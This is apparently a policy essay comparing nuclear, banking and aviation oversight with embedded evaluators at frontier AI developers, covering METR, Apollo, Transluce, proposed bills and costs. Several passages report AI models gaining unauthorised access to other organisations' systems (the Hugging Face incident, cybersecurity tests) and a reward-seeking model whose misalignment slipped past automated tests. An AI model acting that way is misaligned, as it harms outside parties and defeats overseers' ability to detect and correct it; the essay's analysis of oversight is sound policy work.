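In October 2011, two years after Beim's report, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and posted her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014.

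On the recordings, a senior Fed official calls one of Goldman's deals with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, an examiner worries that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from volunteering information in future. Nobody offers the examiners a bribe or a job, but they want Goldman to keep sharing information. That motive will be even stronger for evaluators whose access to an AI developer depends on its consent.

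The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations. It said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance and that its employees had several ways to raise concerns. Goldman said it had policies on conflicts. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, so no court decided whose account was right. The recordings are good evidence of how some examiners talked, but Segarra chose what to record, and they cover one team at one bank. In 2016 the Fed's inspector general found that examiners' willingness to share their views varied among Reserve Banks and among teams within the same Reserve Bank. This finding is consistent with Segarra's account but doesn't prove it, and it suggests that an examiner's immediate manager matters a good deal.

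### How well the safeguards work

| Safeguard | Example | Pressure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Limits of ten years for NRC residents and five for the OCC's lead examiners at large banks | Familiarity | Moderate: newcomers report more violations, but no study has found the best length of stay |
| Second reviewer | The NRC panel that rates serious findings | Leniency by one person | Moderate for measurements that others can repeat; weak for judgements |
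| Separate reporting line | Residents who report to a regional office; FAA advisers for Boeing's unit members | Pressure from the firm | Fairly good that the overseer's employer matters; little on partial separation inside a firm |
| Protected dissent | The NRC's formal procedures for staff who disagree | Pressure from the agency's managers | Weak: mostly surveys and single cases |

An agency can reduce the knowledge it loses through rotation by moving the two residents at a site in different years, so one always knows the place. It can also send in people from other sites for short periods, which provides a fresh view without removing a resident. Neither remedy helps much if a post is vacant, as one was at Davis-Besse for a year.

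Second reviewers work best when they gather their own evidence, as the technicians in the Gujarat experiment did. A manager who reviews only an inspector's draft can remove a finding but can't discover one the inspector left out. Reviewers also need a record of what changed, which is why GAO criticised the OCC for deleting drafts.

A separate reporting line helps designees most, because the pressure on them comes mainly from their employer. Boeing's reorganisation apparently helped, but the company still sets unit members' pay. The FAA could also give its advisers a say in unit members' appraisals, or review the pay and promotions of those who have recently refused to make a finding. The NRC's residents already report separately from the plant, which is probably why the documented complaints about them concern long postings and the agency's own supervisors.

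*Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes the NRC's two formal procedures for internal disagreements. Employees assigned to review a draft can refuse to concur with it, and staff who disagree with an agency position can file a differing professional opinion. The official who refused to concur with the 2026 inspection cuts used the first procedure. The Commission approved most of the cuts anyway, but the objection is on the record, where Congress or a later inquiry can find it. No such record survived from the 2001 meeting on Davis-Besse's shutdown date.

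Such procedures help only employees who are willing to identify themselves to their managers. An anonymous survey reaches the others if the group is large enough to keep individual answers anonymous. Boeing's unit and the NRC's resident inspectors are large enough groups, but with a team of six evaluators at OpenAI, readers could probably guess who wrote each answer. For small teams, an outside body could interview members privately after they leave and publish the combined results for several teams.

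## Embedded evaluators at AI developers and the laws proposed in 2026

Unlike NRC resident inspectors and bank examiners, evaluators can work inside an AI developer only if it agrees. In every arrangement so far, the developer has chosen the evaluator, and no law stops it from letting the agreement lapse or inviting someone else next time.

### The first two visits

In March 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic in which one METR employee tested the company's monitoring of its AI agents. The pilot was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR found several weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR published the results in a wider report on four developers, none of which had the right to approve it. The public version leaves out some supporting context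 without marking each omission.

Anthropic's quick response was a good sign, but nothing obliged it to respond. METR's report describes no formal procedure METR could have used if the company had refused to fix a serious weakness. An NRC resident inspector would take such a problem to the regional office, which can start enforcement.

METR raises its own money. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, partly to pay for risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. It therefore has less reason than a contractor to please a particular developer, though it still needs the developer's permission for access.

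The second visit followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. They had planned two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clarify questions and correct limitations in earlier drafts. They also asked for and received a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

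The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries, far too much for a few people to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Air accident investigators have the legal power to demand missing evidence, but METR and Redwood could only ask for it and report that they had not received it.

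### The pledges of September

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Their permissions would be comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei also proposed that the company could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding because it was unfavourable.

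Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Developers have a practical reason to want embedded evaluators, because an outsider may find a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

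### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a large consulting firm with which it already did a lot of business. Accenture's evaluators will probe Anthropic's newest models for weaknesses, test its safeguards and assess the models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It said in the announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

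Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic had earlier announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and the two companies would develop a joint product for other businesses. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants help to sell. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture might meet that standard because it is so large, but it still has more to lose from an unfavourable finding than a nonprofit does. The Gujarat experiment showed how badly auditors can perform when the firm they audit chooses and pays them.

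The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR will publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

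Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. Embedded evaluations are generally weak on repeatability, since outsiders cannot repeat a test on systems that only the embedded team may use.

### What METR could publish in November

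On 5 November, three weeks after that announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer whose models help build better ones might improve its models faster than it can make them safe. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled.

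METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

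Anthropic's public statement was accurate but more reassuring than its private report. An evaluator who saw only published material could not have discovered this, which is good evidence that access to private documents is worth having.

The assessment also shows how little of the evidence the public may get to see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's post, a broader right than Amodei had described in September. It redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

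Anthropic's reason is serious, because instructions for faster AI research could worsen the problem METR was assessing. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a reader would struggle to tell the difference. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Such evidence most needs a second expert opinion, and the redactions prevent outside experts from giving one.

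METR's right to describe the gaps is still valuable because it tells readers roughly how much they are taking on trust. Letting a third party read the full version would help more. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body in particularly serious cases, but no developer has agreed to this.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment requires.

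| Assessor | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of the model at different stages, and records of its training, testing and monitoring |
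| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to help OpenAI monitor and debug them | Staff who work alongside OpenAI's researchers and analyse the models' internals |

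Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so refusing too much will hurt OpenAI's reputation at least slightly.

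Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is a serious restriction because internal models caused the Hugging Face incident. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce can therefore appeal above OpenAI's management, which METR apparently could not do in its March pilot, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

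Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a reason to want this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret, but the rule also gives the company some control over what its employees can tell the public through Apollo.

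Goodfire's job differs from the others' in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from the other three assessments about whether OpenAI is managing its risks.

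### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

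This last rule could matter a great deal, because the employee with the most important concern may be someone managers would not have thought to approve, and that person will probably keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation. The NRC's rule on resident inspectors' offices addresses the same problem by requiring privacy for employees who come in to report something.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

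Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning what Altman had said in September. He is right about the commitment, because an employee who could not use the company's messaging system or talk freely to colleagues would find it hard to do their job. But OpenAI called the programme a pilot and a first phase, so it could still meet Altman's commitment later.

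The companies have reasons for caution. An evaluator who sits in the office may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and could later work for a competitor. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The companies also worry that a court might order them to hand over an evaluator's notes in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. These concerns justify company laptops, background checks and limits on what evaluators can take away, but they are a weaker reason to restrict which employees an evaluator may speak to inside the building.

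### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges wrote it in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, but most of the argument still applies.

On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR's best reply is that it is willing to disclose these ties and to publish conclusions that Anthropic may not like, as it did in November. Charnock and colleagues add that few people have the necessary skills, so excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would be impractical. They recommend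 disclosing and managing conflicts instead. This is reasonable for former colleagues and acquaintances, but a close relationship with someone at Anthropic should keep an evaluator off the team evaluating Anthropic, as it would in an audit.

METR has six people at Anthropic, whereas the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, which illustrates the complaint about staff. People at METR have argued that developers' reluctance to share access limits their work more than their own capacity does. That argument was stronger before developers began to let evaluators into their offices. METR now has work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations will have to move staff from other projects. METR's new funding should help, though training people for this work takes time.

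METR lacks authority over the developers, and its staff have warned outsiders against assuming that it officially oversees them. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. METR's influence comes from publishing, or from leaving and explaining why. That influence could be considerable while a developer cares about its reputation for safety, but it would be weakest in a crisis, when the company might have the most to lose by listening to METR.

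Besides continuous assessment, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They want developers to grant requests for information by default, give a reason for any refusal, publish a response to the recommendations, and make a senior employee accountable for that response. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to these proposals. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce last four months and six weeks, respectively, and OpenAI decides which requests to grant.

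Voluntary access also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. A developer that invites evaluators risks bad publicity and lawsuits over what they find, while a competitor that refuses avoids both. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), dozens of campaign groups and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

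### Three bills in Congress

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, including the duty to publish a safety framework. The auditors do not have to work inside the company for long.

Members of Congress have proposed three broader bills, which Hashim and colleagues compared in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

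| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who would check developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Federal safety rules, with penalties for violations | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

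The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, said the act would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work.

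The emergency power would give the evaluators an agency that can act on their findings, which METR lacks. But "serious and immediate" is a demanding test. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's staff let the reactor keep running after agreeing that an accident was unlikely within 11 weeks, and officials could reason the same way about an AI model. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, while developers release major models every few months.

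According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach to new models into a formal licensing system. A company could not release an advanced model without approval, so delays would hurt the developer rather than the public. But approval before release would do little about incidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face one.

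Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, much of the checking would fall to independent verification organisations, which are outside the government and the developer, as METR is now. They could probably recruit specialists more easily than a federal agency can, and several could compete to develop better tests. Their independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them. If developers did, the organisations would have a reason to be lenient to win the next contract, much as New York's private garages passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning organisations to developers and paying them from a common fund, the kind of funding Anthropic said it would prefer.

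None of the three bills is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The White House deadline and the Commerce Department's centre

The White House has acted faster than Congress. Companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues reported in early December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

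Several developers could probably meet the deadline with the evaluators they already have. But hiring an auditor requires much less of a developer than giving one an employee's access, and a tight deadline favours firms the developer already knows. Unless the White House also sets rules on independence and access, a developer could comply by paying a business partner for a narrow review.

Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for money or access, but they could come under political pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press cited sources who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). The article does not establish that anyone changed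 a finding.

Informal reporting is a particular problem because it leaves little record. If a White House official asked the centre to be lenient with a favoured company, or harsh with one that had criticised the president, outsiders might never find out. All three bills would put their new regulator in the same department, and the SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, decide whether to block a model. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the regulator's head a fixed term and requiring the regulator to publish its evaluators' findings before the Secretary decides. A fixed term alone would probably not be enough, since Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner before his term had ended.

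## Which features of each model fit frontier AI developers

Congress can combine features from the older oversight models, choosing an inspector's right of access, the method for rating findings and the source of an overseer's salary separately. AI developers differ from nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers, banks and naval contractors in ways that favour some of these features over others.

### Few developers

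Khan (2026) estimates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are roughly five leading developers. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts 54 American nuclear plants and eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's closest supervision, so placing permanent teams at five developers would be a comparatively small task. Naval Reactors, which has two main laboratories, has long overseen a few contractors closely.

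Delegation helps a small staff cover a large amount of work. A regulator overseeing five firms would need it less than the FAA, which oversees about 1,600 manufacturers. Khan thinks that, at this smaller scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Rotating inspectors is harder with so few firms. An NRC resident can move to any of dozens of other plants, but an inspector who leaves OpenAI can only move to a competitor, and would bring some knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. The agency could have inspectors spend a year or two at headquarters between postings, so that much of that knowledge would probably be out of date before they started at the next firm.

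An agency with staff at all five developers could also compare them. If an inspector found a gap in one company's monitoring of its AI agents, colleagues could check the other four that week without revealing which company prompted the check. Evaluators who work under separate confidentiality agreements may not be able to do this.

### No agreed standard

An NRC inspector can check a plant against its licensed design, and the agency's analysts can rate the inspector's findings with a risk model. An AI developer has no licensed design or comparable risk model. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over AI systems or AI's ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's proposed federal framework covers both.

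Existing tests can also miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained and studied. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, even though it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An inspector who only confirmed that Anthropic had run its tests could have passed that model.

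The NRC's access rights would transfer to AI much more easily than its colour-coded safety ratings. Aircraft certification is a worse fit, because a manufacturer's employee acting for the FAA checks that a part complies with a rule, and most of the rules for AI do not exist yet. The FAA can write a special condition for an unusual feature of an airliner, but almost everything about an AI model would need one. Naval Reactors sets its own standards, and it has the advantage of also directing the reactor's design.

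Bank examination comes closest to fitting frontier AI developers, because examiners assess how well a bank manages its risks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends that AI supervisors start by assessing how well a company manages its risks and investigate further where necessary, for instance by trying to replicate a surprising safety result.

Banks have traditionally given supervisors something more concrete to inspect than frontier AI developers do. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes the credit scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for some time and that a supervisor could understand and trace to the bank's documents. Judging a bank's management has not always worked either. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) notes that the three banks regulators closed in spring 2023 were the second,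 third and fourth largest failures in American history by nominal assets.

Until there is a better standard, inspectors could check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. But a company can write a vague framework that is easy to comply with. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must contain, such as which tests the company will run and what results would make it stop.

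### Systems that change within weeks

A reactor changes little over a few months, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. This counts against copying aircraft certification, which approves a particular design. Boeing changed MCAS after its engineers had analysed an earlier version, and AI developers change their models, tools and monitoring far more often.

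Resident inspectors and bank examiners suit frontier AI developers better because they are on site when something changes. But the NRC's procedure for rating a serious finding allows 255 days, which is too slow because a developer would probably have replaced the AI model by then. An AI regulator would need to issue a provisional decision within days and correct it later if necessary.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching audit methods to how quickly the subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, conduct new reviews after major releases or incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that change constantly. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse when they no longer held. Automated monitoring has a precedent in finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under government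 oversight, uses software to search reports of American securities trades for signs of manipulation.

### Risk before release

The FAA's approval of airliners before they carry passengers is an obvious precedent for government approval of AI models before release, but AI models can harm outsiders earlier than that. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a Meta model that compromised another company's systems from a misconfigured test environment. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

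Naval Reactors is the best precedent because it is responsible for a reactor from the first research and oversees the prototypes. Bank examiners can see a new business while the bank is developing it, but the bank usually doesn't need their approval.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes starting oversight earlier by making supervision a legal condition for certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials could then learn of new abilities and internal uses before the public did.

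Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can test intermediate versions of a model while training continues. Early oversight therefore need not delay every training run, and an evaluator working this way would face less schedule pressure than a Boeing unit member.

If the law does require approval, it must also specify what happens when the evaluator is late. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make government evaluation before release mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. Khan observes that this requirement would be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. An understaffed agency that missed its deadlines would in effect approve models without finishing their evaluations.

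### Scarce experts and valuable secrets

The strongest argument for delegation is the shortage of experts. A developer's engineers already understand its models, and the government would not have to outbid other employers to hire them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly follows this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

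Under an AI version of the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme, a developer's employee would decide on the government's behalf whether the developer's model was safe, and might own shares whose value depended on that decision. Anthropic's proposal for an FAA-style regime, as Khan describes it, centres instead on the government's power to block or reverse a deployment.

The NRC and Naval Reactors train their own people instead, but training takes time, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Wills argues that government can attract specialists by offering a chance to serve the public and real decision-making power. That will work for some people, but the pay gap remains after they join, and Wills acknowledges that it makes officials more likely to become too deferential to the industry.

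Naval Reactors and bank supervisors are better precedents for handling developers' secrets than the NRC, because they work with information that they can't publish, whereas the NRC routinely publishes its inspection reports. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to AI supervision, argues that the federal government is too prone to leaks and Chinese espionage to have access to AI companies' secrets. The danger is real, since an agency that knew the secrets of all five developers would be a very valuable target.

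On-site work reduces that danger because supervisors could examine a model's internals at the developer's offices without taking a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Charnock and colleagues note that governments must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer could have a similar right to object to an individual supervisor, provided that it could not choose the replacement or keep objecting indefinitely.

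### The case for government supervisors

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that because supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, it should be used only when no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of that discretion, and supervision could work. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. Supervisors could begin by gathering information and spreading good practices between developers, and later delay releases or revoke licences if serious risks appeared.

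The danger of giving officials discretion is that they will use it arbitrarily and companies won't know how to comply. Wills replies that good design and careful hiring can limit the problem, and that rigid rules would soon be out of date. The point about rigid rules is convincing while nobody knows which rules would work. Whether design and hiring can limit arbitrary decisions depends on who controls the agency, but requiring the agency to publish reasons for each major decision would make favouritism easier to detect.

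Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, made a similar case in the *Wall Street Journal*. *Experts Everywhere* quotes them as calling bank supervision the best framework for AI, because banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval". Industry fees could fund the AI supervisor they propose. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure.

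Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but they were too slow to make the bank fix them. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Credit Suisse, where the Swiss regulator raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed that same year. These failures are a better reason to set deadlines after which stronger action follows automatically than to keep supervisors out of the firm, since the supervisors did learn about the problems. This weakens the blog's best objection, which is that examiners failed to prevent the bank failures of 2023.

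### The case for private auditors and verifiers

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, so that the public does not have to rely on developers' own claims or depend entirely on the government's technical ability. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company says. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

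Private auditors have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat if developers choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and propose standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay. These proposals are sensible but leave the payment problem unsolved. Several of the co-authors work at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could expect to carry out such audits.

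Other proposals would give private checkers an official role. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. The state would set safety outcomes and license competing organisations to certify that developers meet them. Such an organisation would be a designee, but unlike Boeing's unit members, who work for Boeing, its staff would not work for the developer.

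Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would keep their standards current. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still select and pay the tester. That would make the separation much less useful, because verifiers could compete by being easy to satisfy.

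AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. An insurer has good reason to find risks that could lead to a claim, but little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit, and the worst AI accidents could far exceed any limit. Connecticut's new law allows a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers, which may provide some evidence about them.

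Charnock and colleagues want developers to agree to continuous embedded assessment now, without waiting for legislation. The main difficulty is that a developer can refuse. They also discuss exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish, though they want guarantees that developers cannot block findings.

They reply that the recommendations are a starting point, and there is a precedent for moving from agreement to law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread, published its findings and expelled banks that failed. Statute later took over this role. But member banks feared expulsion, and METR has no power to expel an AI developer.

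### What resident teams would cost

Suppose the government put teams of 6, 12 or 20 people at each of five developers, and each person cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits at public rates, or $1 million at industry rates. These round numbers are illustrative and leave out headquarters staff and computing.

| Team at each developer | Total staff | Compared with the NRC's 150 residents | Yearly cost at public rates | Yearly cost at industry rates |
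|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20% | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| 12 | 60 | 40% | $15 million | $60 million |
| 20 | 100 | 67% | $25 million | $100 million |

Even the largest service would have fewer people than the NRC's resident programme. Twenty people per developer would also be in line with the Fed, which in 2014 assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

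Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Congress authorised $27 million a year to help the FAA recruit specialists, slightly more than it would cost to employ 100 people for embedded AI oversight at public-sector rates. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, in its arrangement with Accenture. Half of that annual amount would pay for 20 evaluators at every developer at industry rates.

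Computing could add a good deal to the cost. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing in their investigation at OpenAI. Computing for one investigation of that size at each developer every month would cost $24 million a year in total, nearly as much as the salaries of the largest service at public rates.

Training, internal use, testing and release all need watching. A team of six could assign only one or two people to each, with no cover for illness or holidays. A team of twelve could assign three to each, and a team of twenty could assign five, enough for a second opinion on difficult findings.

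A team of six inspectors could not read everything. If each member spent 1,500 hours a year on direct inspection, the team would have 9,000 hours, more than four times what a typical two-reactor site received before the NRC's cuts. But METR and Redwood had 1.2 million message board entries from a single incident. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 3,300 hours, more than a third of the team's annual total. Inspectors would have to rely on samples and on AI tools, which they would also need to check for errors.

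Recruitment is probably the hardest part. If a fifth of a 100-person service left each year, it would have to replace 20 experts from a small pool that the developers also hire from. Paying industry rates would help, and a levy on the developers could fund it, at $20 million for each of the largest teams.

### Combining the models

Government residents could work with outside specialists, as the NRC's residents work with visiting experts. The residents would have a legal right of access and stay long enough to learn how the company works. They could call in specialists from an organisation such as Apollo Research or Goodfire for questions about, for example, a model's internal workings. Under the same assumptions, it would cost $35 million a year to employ twelve residents per developer at public-sector pay and a shared pool of 20 specialists at industry pay.

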